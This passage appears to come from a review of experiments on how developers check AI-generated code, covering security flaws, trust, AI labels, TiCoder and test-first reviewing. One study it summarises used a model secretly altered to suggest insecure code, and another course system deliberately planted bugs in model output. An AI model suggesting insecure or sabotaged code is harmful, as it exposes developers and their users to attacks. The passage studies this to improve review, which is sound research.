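Since everyone failed, the overall score could not show whether Copilot made security worse. However, more programs worked with Copilot. In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 people without it, in 62 minutes. A program that does not run is unlikely to reach users, so an assistant can increase the number of insecure programs in use without making any single program less secure.

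Mousavi and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, in which 25 students and professionals worked on two tasks in C. Copilot improved security only for the more complex problems. Across the experiments, people who used assistants handed in a lot of insecure code, but often no more than people who worked without them, so the results do not support a general rule that assistants make code less secure. In Mousavi's experiment, Copilot was running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these rates too describe an older generation of assistants.

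### Accepting insecure suggestions

With an ordinary assistant, the amount of insecure code depends on both how often the model suggests it and how developers respond. To study the response alone, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a model altered to suggest insecure code for the study's tasks. Its rates therefore measure how developers respond to insecure suggestions, not how often an ordinary assistant makes them.

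The 30 participants were professional developers from three companies, with ten years of programming experience on average. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. They had to write code to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a database and find the IP address of a domain name. Ten had a generation tool, which wrote a whole snippet from a description in English. Another ten had a completion tool, which proposed the next piece of the code they were typing. The last ten had no AI tool. The participants did not know that the researchers had altered the model.

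| Security flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The main figures show the share of developers whose code had the flaw, and those in brackets show the share whose flaw came from a suggestion they had accepted. In a command injection attack, someone adds an operating-system command to the input, which here is the domain name.

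Developers using the generation tool accepted the insecure code in 70% to 90% of cases. They typically typed a short description, skimmed the result and checked that it produced the right output. The completion tool had less influence, partly because most of its users began by searching the web. The tool had no chance to suggest anything when they pasted in finished code, and when they retyped code they had found, they already knew what they wanted to write and often ignored the suggestions.

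Having a plan did not always protect the developers. One had chosen a safe encryption mode, but while fixing an unrelated error, he let the completion tool replace the safe mode with the weak one. This is a failure of what the previous section called persistence, because he gave up a sound choice he had made on his own.

Developers who accept a flawed suggestion might also have written flawed code without it. 90% of the developers without a tool wrote a database query open to SQL injection, the same share as with the generation tool. In the domain-name task, most of them avoided command injection only because the function they used is safe by default. One developer without a tool admitted that he had made his code secure by accident while trying to get rid of errors.

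#### Why some developers refused

Three of the ten developers with the generation tool rejected at least some of the insecure code. One wrote the domain-name program without opening the tool. She said that if she had started with the tool, its code would have seemed like the only solution. She had noticed this in an earlier task, where she had used the tool "before brainstorming on my own". This is only one person's account, but it describes anchoring and an attempt to avoid it by working independently first. She still kept a fixed key in her encryption program.

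Another developer, who knew the attacks, changed the database query so that the database would treat the user's text as data, and he filtered suspicious characters out of the domain name. Oh and colleagues counted the filter as secure, although it blocked only two characters and let through the semicolon, which can also separate commands. He also noticed the problem with the fixed encryption key that the tool had suggested and tried to generate a random one, but he ran into errors and ran out of time, so he accepted the fixed key.

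A third developer rejected the tool's code for two tasks because he doubted it would work. He said he would happily have used it if he had known the tool was reliable. His refusal had the same result as a security check, but he was not looking for security holes.

Expertise helped less than one might expect. None of the eight cybersecurity specialists with an AI tool created a safe encryption key. Most of the specialists already knew about problems such as SQL injection but said they had concentrated on getting the programs to work in the time available. Years of programming experience did not predict who accepted the suggestions either. However, the groups were small, and participants may have been less careful than usual because the tasks had nothing to do with their real jobs.

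Participants who wrote secure code in Perry's experiment also relied less directly on the assistant. In 87% of secure answers, the final code differed considerably from anything the assistant had produced. In the encryption task, people with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 22% for the others. Many participants pasted the assistant's last answer into their next request, but much less often in requests that led to secure code. Those requests more often described the task, declared the function to be written or supplied a helper function.

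Changing the assistant's settings was also associated with more secure code. Among people who adjusted how varied the model's answers should be, 20% wrote insecure code in the encryption task, compared with 70% of those who left the setting alone. These results don't show that editing code or changing a setting makes code safer, because more skilled programmers may do these things and write safer code for other reasons.

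### Confidence in insecure code

Perry and colleagues asked participants after each task how secure they thought their answer was. Participants with the AI assistant gave higher average ratings than those without it on all five tasks, although a smaller share of their answers was secure on four of them. On four tasks, they also rated their incorrect answers as more correct than the other group rated its own.

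Participants who trusted the assistant more tended to write less secure code. In the folder task, those who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated their trust in its security at 4.0 out of 5, while those who wrote secure code rated it at 1.5. Misplaced trust may have led the first group to check the code less. But a programmer who knows little about security is likely both to trust the assistant and to write insecure code, so the ratings alone do not prove that trust caused the mistakes.

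Mousavi's experiment suggests that much of this overconfidence is unrelated to AI. After each task, developers rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely, though none of them had. Three people disagreed in the 44 ratings after using Copilot, and eight did in the 44 ratings after working unaided. The difference was not statistically significant, and most people were wrong about their code with or without Copilot.

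Developers also accept code without being confident in it. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, all ten developers with the generation tool rated the domain-name task as very easy, yet developers in every group reported low confidence that they understood their code for that task. Four developers with the generation tool copied its suggestions without being sure they understood them, then submitted the code once its output matched the task. Telling such developers to trust the tool less would not help much, since they already had doubts and went ahead because the program worked.

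### Defects that passed the developers' own tests

Some participants tested the code they had accepted. In Perry's signing task, one person received an insecure answer that worked except for a missing import statement. The participant added the import, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it when they passed. Another asked for the C function, got a version that left out the commas, asked again and tested the result. The tests did not reveal that the block of memory was too small for the finished text or that some numbers would overflow.

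The basic tests supplied in *Lost at C* did little to filter out security problems. In the assisted group, functions that passed them had an average of 2.24 severe weaknesses each, about the same as all functions that compiled. One student accepted a suggestion for converting a list item to text. It passed the basic tests, but a long item name would have made it write past the end of the available memory. The maximum length was given near the top of the file the student was editing.

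These tests missed the holes because they covered only what the program should do. The same tests would have missed them even if developers had written them before seeing the code. A list of forbidden behaviour might have helped.

Perry's folder task required a program that would not open files outside a folder named `/safedir`. One participant passed this instruction to the AI assistant and accepted its code, which checked that the file's path began with `/safedir`. But in a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so `/safedir/../private.txt` passes the check and leads outside the folder. A reviewer who had written a test for the folder rule using that path would have seen the program fail.

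Someone has to think of the two dots to write such a test. Perry and colleagues report that the people who solved this task securely mostly either knew beforehand how to resolve a path to its true location or learned it while searching the web. Writing an expectation first does not supply missing knowledge, but it can keep developers from using the assistant's answer to decide what counts as complete. In the encryption task, one participant received code that left out the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. Because the code did not return a tag, the participant concluded that none was needed.

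In Mousavi's experiment, only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review a working Gmail program for security, but finished the task without following its relevant advice about storing credentials. The other asked Copilot to double-check its work, and Copilot replaced code that would have trusted any certificate.

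Mousavi and colleagues later added a request to the end of 38 recorded conversations, asking the same model, Copilot, for a security review. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified protocol and 42% of the missing server checks. It did not mention several protections that the developers had left out of every Gmail program, including one against forged requests.

### Distrust of AI-generated code

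If developers trust AI assistants too much, warning them that an AI wrote the code might help them review it better. Two experiments published in 2026 measured how people respond to such labels. In both, researchers misled participants about who or what wrote the code to separate the effect of the label from that of the code's quality.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a fictional AI tool. Passages labelled for some participants were unlabelled for others, so the researchers could compare how participants reviewed identical code with and without the label.

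The eye tracker recorded how long a reviewer's gaze rested on a passage and how far it jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading rather than skimming. Reviewers spent more time on labelled code, especially when it was complicated. The label added about 5 seconds (a third) to the time spent on one six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) to the time spent on a 25-line passage. Many reviewers said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their jumps did not change, which suggests that they looked at it for longer without reading it more closely.

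Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many defects the reviewers found, so their experiment does not show whether longer viewing led to more discoveries. They had planted faults in the files to make the reviews realistic, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. They cite a 2017 study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more faults. Looking longer may have helped those people find faults, or they may have looked longer at a line after spotting something wrong with it.

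The label may have done more than arouse suspicion, because it also highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen of the 32 reviewers said they used the prompt. Some treated it as documentation, but seven used it at least partly as a requirement and checked the code against it, looking back and forth between the two. This comparison may account for some of the extra time. Checking code against its stated purpose is closer to writing expectations first than general suspicion is, although a prompt contains only what the requester thought to ask for.

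Beliefs about AI also influenced what reviewers looked for. Twelve said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and focused on style and readability, while those who trusted it less focused on logical errors. A reviewer who misjudges which mistakes AI tends to make could spend the extra time checking for the wrong problems.

Earlier eye-tracking studies summarised by Khojah and colleagues also found changes in where people look. In 2020, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when a change was labelled as machine-generated. This shift helps only if the tests were not derived from the code. In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that developers who knew Copilot had written the code searched more and switched more often between code and comments.

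In the other experiment from 2026, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals and analysed the answers of the 93 who consented and passed the attention checks. Participants compared two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities in Java programs and picked the one they thought was better. The researchers then told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again. In fact, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches.

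Participants switched to the other patch in 17% of cases when told that their chosen patch came from an AI, compared with 6% when told that it came from a person. The students accounted for the whole difference, switching in 19% and 6% of cases respectively, while the professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label. Fourteen professionals are too few to show that professionals have no such bias. The statistical test also treats four choices by the same person as independent, which probably overstates the certainty of the result. The effect was limited, since participants usually kept their chosen patch even when told that an AI wrote it, and more than 70% of all explanations for the final choice did not take the source into account.

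Switching patches did not improve security, because all the patches had passed the relevant tests and the researchers had checked by hand that they could fix the vulnerabilities without changing the programs' original behaviour. Participants who switched because of the label had learned nothing new about the code. Avoiding AI-written code could make software safer where it is worse than the alternative, but developers would also reject good code.

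Distrust can make reviewers spend more time on a program, but they may still not know what it should do. Someone suspicious of the refund function from the first section might look at `day < 30` for an extra 15 seconds and miss the error, unless they remember that the shop's rule includes day 30.

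## Experiments in which people settle the expected behaviour first

Developers who accept faulty code often have no clear idea of what it should do. Settling the expected behaviour before any code appears might help, but few experiments have tried this with AI-generated code. The closest is the user study of TiCoder, the tool from the first section that presents test cases to a developer before it displays any programs. Other experiments study parts of the practice, such as choosing tests before a model writes the code, or explaining each line before it appears.

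### The TiCoder user study

Fakhoury and colleagues recruited 15 programmers, a mix of Microsoft staff and doctoral students. Eleven had used Python for more than five years. Each person did three tasks over a video call, with up to 15 minutes per task:

- decide whether a text consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by one underscore
- find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0
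- find the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers in a list.

The researchers prepared five programs for each task. Four were incorrect programs written by GPT-3.5, and the fifth was a correct solution from the benchmark that supplied the task. Participants had to say which program, if any, was correct. They could run the programs but not edit them.

Each participant used a different assistant for each task. One assistant displayed all five programs at once. Another began with two tests, each with an input and a proposed output, and the participant judged whether a correct program should pass them. The third showed only the inputs, and the participant supplied the outputs. The last two assistants then removed every program that conflicted with the participant's answers. Participants who answered correctly saw three or four programs instead of five, and could still view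 and run the tests.

| Measure (average) | Code at once | Judged two proposed outputs | Supplied two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Judging proposed outputs first more than doubled correctness compared with seeing the code immediately ($p = 0.001$). The gain from supplying outputs first was smaller and not statistically significant. Participants also reported lower cognitive load with both question-first assistants, based on combined ratings of mental demand, effort, stress, pace and confidence. Task times, which included answering the questions, did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the extra step made the tasks longer.

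Some of the people who saw the code at once made the kind of mistake that writing specifications or tests first is meant to prevent. In the underscore task, three of them each chose a different wrong program. One had not run any of the programs. The other two had written tests after seeing the code, but none of their tests exposed the fault. In the product task, two people tested only some of the programs, guided by a first guess about which was correct.

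#### How the correctness score works

An answer counted as correct only if the participant judged the tests correctly and picked the right program. People who saw the code immediately had no tests to judge, so the scoring slightly favoured them.

Fakhoury and colleagues scored each answer as 0 or 1. With 15 answers per assistant, every average would be a multiple of one fifteenth, such as 0.80 or 0.87. Unequal groups would explain the averages of 0.84 and 0.64. Eleven correct answers out of 13 is 0.846, and 11 out of 17 is 0.647, which become 0.84 and 0.64 if the third decimal is dropped. The remaining average, 0.40, is exactly six out of 15. These groups add up to the 45 tasks that 15 people completed, and they also fit the average times. For example, 3,694 seconds divided among 13 people gives the reported 284.15.

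These counts are a reconstruction, because the paper does not give them, and its design called for equal use of the three assistants. If the counts are right, the pairing of people, tasks and assistants was not fully balanced. One different answer would change the average in a group of this size by six to eight percentage points.

#### What the comparison cannot separate

A better result with TiCoder could come from the questions or from the filtering. Participants who answered questions also had tests they could run and worked examples of what the task meant.

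Having fewer wrong programs could raise the score even if the questions taught participants nothing. Suppose 40% of people choose the correct program out of five, and 15% choose each of the four wrong ones. If two wrong programs disappear and people choose among the rest in the same proportions, the share who choose correctly becomes

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.15 + 0.15} \approx 0.57$$

If the two missing programs were the most tempting ones and 50% of people had chosen one or the other, the share would be 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. Filtering alone could therefore explain anything from a modest part of the improvement to nearly all of it. The filter was also sure to help because the researchers had picked tests that would remove one or two wrong programs, whereas tests taken straight from a model might remove none.

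The examples may also have helped people ask questions about the task. People who saw the code at once had trouble asking the interviewer what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they had made up an example, while people with the other two assistants could point to the tests on their screen. An example can clarify a request just as well after someone has seen the code, so this benefit does not depend on seeing the examples first.

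Two more groups would have separated these explanations. One would answer the questions and then see all five programs. The other would see only the three or four remaining programs, without answering any questions. Even then, the experiment would test only part of what writing first involves, because a model had written the tests and chosen the inputs. Participants didn't have to think of testing an empty list or a boundary case, which is much of the work in the refund example. They also picked from a set that contained a correct program, whereas a reviewer usually has a single program that may be wrong.

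### Approving an expected result and writing one

The missing-number task shows how approving an expectation differs from writing one. The first test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6. The correct output is 0, because counting starts from 0 and the list does not contain it. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output accepted it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 0 and half answered 3, the first gap inside the list.

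The proposed 0 may have surprised people, leading them to reread the description and notice the words "starting from 0", or they may have accepted it just because it was proposed. The result fits both explanations because 0 was correct. Proposing 3 and counting how many people rejected it would have been more informative, but nobody in the experiment saw that version. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not have caught the mistake.

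In the underscore task, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them. But one of them was true for "Hello_world", which plainly breaks the rule because it starts with a capital letter. An output of 3 in the missing-number task would be much harder to reject, because half of the people who worked out the answer themselves got 3.

The score of 0.84 therefore comes from drafts that were either correct or obviously wrong. A correct draft can save people from their own mistakes, which may be why approving a draft worked better than writing one here. The experiment did not include drafts with subtle mistakes, which could anchor people to a wrong answer.

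Wrong expected results were also unusually harmful in TiCoder. When a participant answered 3, the assistant removed every program that returned 0, including the correct one, so the participant never saw a mismatch and had no reason to reconsider. Under the procedure from the first section, a reviewer who had written down 3 would see a correct program return 0, reread the request, and probably find the mistake. The score of 0.64 comes from people who wrote expected results for an automatic filter, and people who write them for their own review might do better. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip a question they are unsure about, which would prevent some of these errors but not those made by users who are confident in a wrong answer.

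### Results with an ideal user

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder without people on 591 Python problems from the MBPP and HumanEval benchmarks. For each problem, a model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests. The researchers used the benchmark's own solution to supply the answers a user would have given, so every answer was correct. The table gives the share of problems that GPT-4-32k, one of seven models, solved with a single program.

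| Help given | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 61% |
| Ideal user judges one test | 82% | 76% |
| Ideal user judges one test and corrects its output | 85% | 81% |
| Ideal user does the same for up to five tests | 86% | 83% |
| One of the benchmark's tests in the prompt | 78% | 65% |
| All of the benchmark's tests in the prompt | 81% | 70% |

The rows with an ideal user measure filtering, because the model had already written its programs and the user's answers determined which of them TiCoder ranked first. The last two rows measure steering, because the model was given the tests before it wrote the code. No person read a program in either case, so the table contains no evidence about the checking effect.

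The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points from up to five questions, but the figures in its results table average only 33.5 points across the seven models and two benchmarks, even in the version where the user corrects outputs. Weaker models gained the most. Fakhoury and colleagues describe the simulation as an upper limit on what real users could achieve.

The human participants did better when they only judged tests than when they corrected outputs, whereas an ideal user always did better by correcting outputs. This is probably because people make mistakes an ideal user never makes, such as answering 3 when the correct output is 0. Someone who relied on a simulation without such mistakes would choose the version of TiCoder that worked less well with people.

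Before the user study, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) proposed the workflow and tested it in the same kind of simulation, with Codex and no human participants. The share of MBPP problems solved rose by 22 percentage points after one question and by 38 after five.

### Choosing tests before the model writes the code

In TiCoder, the programs exist before the questions start. In an experiment planned in Spain, people will instead settle the tests before a model writes any code. Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs*, a registered report, which reviewers accept before the researchers collect the data.

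Participants will use CURRANTE, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. They start from a written specification of a programming problem, and a model drafts tests from it. For each test, they can request an explanation, have the model rewrite it, or delete it. When they are satisfied with the tests, the model writes a function and CURRANTE runs the tests on it. If any fail, participants can change the tests or request a new function. Each person will solve one medium-difficulty problem, and the session will last 30 to 45 minutes.

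Everyone will use the same workflow, and only the problem will vary from person to person. The results can therefore show how people revise draft tests and, for example, whether those who revise more tend to succeed more often. They cannot show whether choosing tests first improves anything, because no group will go straight to the code.

The main measure of success, whether the function passes every test in the final set, also has a weakness because participants control that set. They could get a perfect score by deleting a correct test that the function fails. Rosa and colleagues also plan to measure how much of the code the tests run and how varied the tests are, which would reveal a set that checks very little but not a wrong expected result. Grading the functions with the benchmark's own tests would solve this problem.

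Rosa and colleagues presented the plan publicly in March 2026, without results.

### Explaining each step before seeing the code

Some teaching tools hide generated code until the student has described what it should do. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested one such tool, Lead-and-Reveal, in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*. A model first writes the whole program, which stays hidden. The student then answers a question about what the next step should do, and a correct answer reveals the next line of code. After several wrong answers, the tool gives the answer and moves on.

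In their first experiment, 82 students practised with one of eight versions of the tool, about ten students per version. One version only displayed the code with an explanation, and the other seven required some activity, such as putting scrambled lines in order or predicting the values of variables. The students then wrote two similar programs without AI. Those who had used Lead-and-Reveal averaged 58.3, compared with 31.5 for those who had only seen the code and explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, because the p-value was 0.058 and the researchers needed one below 0.007 to account for making seven comparisons. They calculated that a study of this kind would need 153 students to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

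A second experiment did not reproduce the apparent advantage. In it, 42 students each used three versions, and Lead-and-Reveal required short written answers instead of multiple choice. Students scored a mean of 55.0 with Lead-and-Reveal, 57.6 with plain display, and 64.3 with a version that displayed the code and made them predict what it would do. None of these differences was significant. Students took an average of 857 seconds with Lead-and-Reveal and 471 with plain display, although they rated their workload about the same.

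Kazemitabaar and colleagues also emphasise that, after Lead-and-Reveal, students' confidence in their ability was slightly related to how well they later did ($r = 0.26$), while the correlation for plain display was weaker and not significant ($r = 0.16$). They did not test whether the two correlations differ, and with 42 students the gap could easily be due to chance.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about finding defects. The researchers assumed that the code behind Lead-and-Reveal was correct. Another version in the first experiment had deliberate errors for students to fix, but the scores measured what students learned, not how many errors they found. The students' comments do show that hiding code does not make people's judgments independent of it if the questions are based on it. Lead-and-Reveal's questions came from the hidden program, so a student with a different solution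 in mind had to work out what the model had done. One felt they were "constantly guessing what the AI was doing", and another found that the questions changed their expectations of how to solve the problem. TiCoder avoided this problem by having the model write its tests from the task description, with an empty function in place of the code.

### Reacting to a failing test

Writing expectations first is only useful if people respond well when the code does not meet them. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied such responses in the work of 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students described a task to GPT-4o-mini, received a program, and saw whether it passed hidden tests that the teachers had written. If it failed, they could edit the code or send the model another request.

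The researchers did not want students to succeed by prompting alone. When the model's program passed all the tests, their system had the model plant a small bug in it, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one. The system then checked that the altered program ran but failed a test. Students knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, but not whether a particular bug was accidental or planted. For about 14% of the programs that passed, the system failed to plant a bug that met these conditions, so the student received the correct program.

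The table covers students' responses when the first program in a session was faulty. Editing counts as a fix if the code passed before the student went back to the model, and prompting counts as a fix if the model's next program was correct before the system altered it.

| Response | Natural bug | Planted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Sent another request first | 52% | 31% |
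| Fixed the bug, all students | 51% | 90% |
| Fixed the bug by editing | 63% | 92% |
| Fixed the bug by prompting | 43% | 88% |
| Median number of characters changed when editing | 24 | 4 |

Students repaired most planted bugs once a test had failed, but planted bugs are not necessarily easier to repair than natural ones of the same kind. The system planted a bug only after the model had solved the task, so students who got one had usually described the task well and needed only a small repair. In the hardest task, adding binary numbers, 93% of first programs had a natural bug and only 4% had a planted one. Pădurean and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as causal. The 88% for prompting needs particular care, because a model that has just solved a task will probably solve it again whatever the student writes.

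The study had no group without tests, so it cannot show how many of these bugs students would have noticed by reading. The students also had not written the expected results themselves, which helped in one session the paper describes. A student who had to sort part of an array asked the model to reverse it instead, and the model did so correctly. The program failed the teachers' test, and the student noticed the misunderstanding and asked for sorting. If the student had written the tests from the same misunderstanding, the program would have passed, as in the earlier example of the emails to last week's customers.

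### Writing tests with guidance or with generated drafts

TiCoder raised the question of whether people should write expected results themselves or approve a model's drafts. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) compared similar kinds of help for whole sets of tests. Eighteen students received two Java programs, one that steers a Mars rover and one that scores bowling, with the requirements and a few starter tests. Eight students used TestCompass, which describes behaviour they have not tested yet but writes no test code. The other ten used general assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, which could write the tests for them. The researchers had assigned nine students to each group, but moved one who did not use TestCompass to the other group.

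| Average per student | Rover: TestCompass | Rover: general AI | Bowling: TestCompass | Bowling: general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time working on tests | 22.3 min | 11.1 min | 27.1 min | 8.9 min |
| Time consulting the AI | 2.3 min | 13.5 min | 2.5 min | 12.4 min |
| Number of tests | 12.0 | 28.3 | 17.9 | 27.6 |
| Requirements covered | 85% | 91% | 89% | 96% |
| Artificial faults detected | 79% | 85% | 81% | 92% |
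| Tests with errors | 0% | 0.3% | 11% | 2.6% |

Fang and colleagues measured fault detection with a program that makes many small changes to the code and counts how many cause a test to fail. They describe the quality of the two groups' tests as mostly comparable, because the differences in coverage and fault detection were not significant. With 18 students, though, only very large differences would have been significant. Tests from the group using general assistants averaged higher on both measures in both tasks, so the results are also compatible with a real disadvantage for students who write their own tests.

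The students could read the finished program throughout, so the experiment does not test the effect of writing tests before seeing the code. It does show how easily people can rely on the code instead of the requirements. TestCompass finds lines that no test has run, and a model then reads the program and recommends a test and its expected outcome. In the rover task, students who used TestCompass spent an average of 0.2 minutes on the requirements, compared with 3 minutes for the other group, a significant difference. In the bowling task, the two groups spent about the same time on them. If the rover program had contained a fault, the recommended outcome could have included it, and a student who had barely looked at the requirements would have had little chance of noticing.

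One student with a general assistant divided the work differently. The student asked it for a checklist of situations to test and a file of unfinished tests, then completed the tests personally. The model therefore suggested inputs while the student decided the expected results, which is close to the TiCoder version in which people supplied the outputs.

### What a decisive experiment would need

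None of these experiments compares people who write down the expected behaviour before reading generated code with people who write it down afterwards. Experiments on review order come closer, but they used human-written code. A direct test could use the first section's design for measuring the checking effect, in which everyone reviews the same code, so neither steering nor filtering can affect the result. The people who read the code first would also need to write down their expectations afterwards. Some of the programs would need to be correct so that the test could measure false alarms, because counting only the defects found would give a perfect score to a group that rejected every program.

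The group that reads first must also write expectations, because extra attention to the code can help even when the order stays the same. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that highlights important choices in the code and offers alternatives, such as a safer way to store passwords. The 18 participants produced significantly fewer vulnerabilities with it than with an ordinary assistant, although they had not settled anything in advance. If a trial compared writing first with ordinary reading alone, this kind of attention could explain a better result. A third group that only reads would show how much writing helps in either order. The same doubt applies to the forcing designs for AI advice described earlier, since making people wait worked about as well as making them decide first.

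The number of people depends on the size of the difference that the researchers want to detect. Suppose each person reviews one faulty program, and the share who find the defect is $p_1$ in one group and $p_2$ in the other, with an average of $\bar p$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

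people. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.842 to the 80% chance. If 40% find the defect in one group and 60% in the other, the top of the fraction is about 3.88 and the bottom is 0.04, which gives 97 people per group.

| Share who find the defect, reading first | Share who find it, writing first | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 388 |
| 40% | 60% | 97 |
| 40% | 84% | 18 |

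The last row uses the difference between seeing the code immediately and judging two outputs in the TiCoder study. An effect that large would be fairly easy to detect, but filtering probably accounts for a good deal of it. With only 15 people per group, an experiment would have about a one in five chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%.

Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each person review several programs. Four reviews by one person provide less information than four reviews by different people, because a careful reviewer tends to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.3, the required number of reviews grows by a factor of $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$. Each group then needs about 184 reviews, or 47 people with four programs each. Having everyone work in both orders, much as each TiCoder participant used all three assistants, would reduce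 the number of people further. But it would be risky, because someone who has just written expectations for one program may keep thinking that way while reading the next.

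## Experiments on test-first work with human-written code

Programmers argued about whether tests should come before code long before AI assistants existed, and researchers ran experiments on the question. In some, developers wrote tests before or after their own code. In others, reviewers read tests before or after someone else's code, or testers worked from the specification or from the code. Each experiment covers only part of the practice of writing expectations and then reading code from another source.

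### Where test-first work comes from

Test-driven development became known as a core practice of Extreme Programming, a method of building software in small increments with constant automated testing. Kent Beck, the programmer most closely associated with test-driven development, described it in his 2003 book *Test-Driven Development: By Example*. His rule is to write new code only when an automated test fails. *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* (2021) contrasts this with test-last development, in which developers write tests to check features they have already built.

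Supporters of writing tests first say that it limits what the code has to do, makes the developer think about design early, and reduces worry about mistakes (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020, *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*). These reasons do not include keeping the code from influencing the tester, since the same person writes both.

Philip Zembrod (2010), a test engineer at Google, suggested in *Test Driven Code Review* that reviewers follow a similar order and read the tests in a change before the code. He argued that tests often answer the questions a reviewer starts with: "What is this about? What is it supposed to do?" A reader, Arjan Kranenburg, replied that this might make reviewers less objective, because they could start to think like the person who wrote the tests, who usually also wrote the code.

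### Reading the tests before the code

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues tried this order in *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), an online experiment with 93 developers, most of them experienced professionals. Each person reviewed one or two changes to JPacman, a small open-source Java project. The changes contained both tests and production code, the code that users run. Together, the two changes had nine bugs, such as a wrong boundary check, and five maintainability problems, such as a misleading variable name. The researchers had planted nearly all of them.

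Reviewers saw the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code. Those who had both could switch between them as often as they liked. Nobody had a time limit.

| Average per review | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
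| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | – |
| Maintainability problems found in tests | 18% | 13% | – |
| Time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Reviewers who started with the tests found significantly more bugs in the tests and significantly fewer maintainability problems in the production code. No other difference between the two orders, including time, was significant. After adjusting for experience, time and the change under review, Spadini and colleagues estimated that starting with the tests more than tripled the odds of finding a test bug and lowered the odds of finding a maintainability problem in the production code by 71%. Two outside raters who did not know the reading order saw no difference in the quality of the comments.

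The first row matters most to a reviewer who wants to find faults in the code. People who read the tests first found no larger a share of the production bugs than people who never saw the tests. Spadini and colleagues describe the share as unchanged but acknowledge that their sample was too small to detect minor effects. The results for maintainability rest on only five problems, and which change people reviewed mattered more than the order in which they read it. The group sizes are also uncertain, because the paper reports 154 reviews but its breakdown by condition adds to 183.

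These reviewers read tests that someone else had written and did not have to work out or record an expected result before seeing the code. The experiment therefore measured the effect of reading order, not the effect of committing to an expectation. Reading a faulty test first could even make the review worse. If the author of the refund function had also written a test that expected 500 cents on day 30, the reviewer would learn the wrong rule from the test and then find code that agreed with it.

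An earlier experiment by Winkler and colleagues came closer, because its participants wrote tests while inspecting software. According to Spadini and colleagues, it showed no large gains or losses in effectiveness or efficiency.

Spadini and colleagues also surveyed 103 other developers, and only 18% said they always or almost always began a review with the tests. Some considered production code more important, and others did not trust the tests to be good. One preferred to read the production code and form an opinion about what needed testing before looking at the tests. Forming an opinion first helps the reviewer judge the tests independently, but the code can still influence what the reviewer thinks is correct.

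### File position in a review

Reading the tests first may have revealed more test bugs simply because people pay more attention to what they see first. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) studied this effect without changing the kind of file that came first. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name can determine when a reviewer reaches it.

The researchers first examined 219,476 proposed changes to 138 Java projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Files near the end of a change's file list received fewer review comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. But a file with fewer comments may have fewer faults, so they also ran an experiment.

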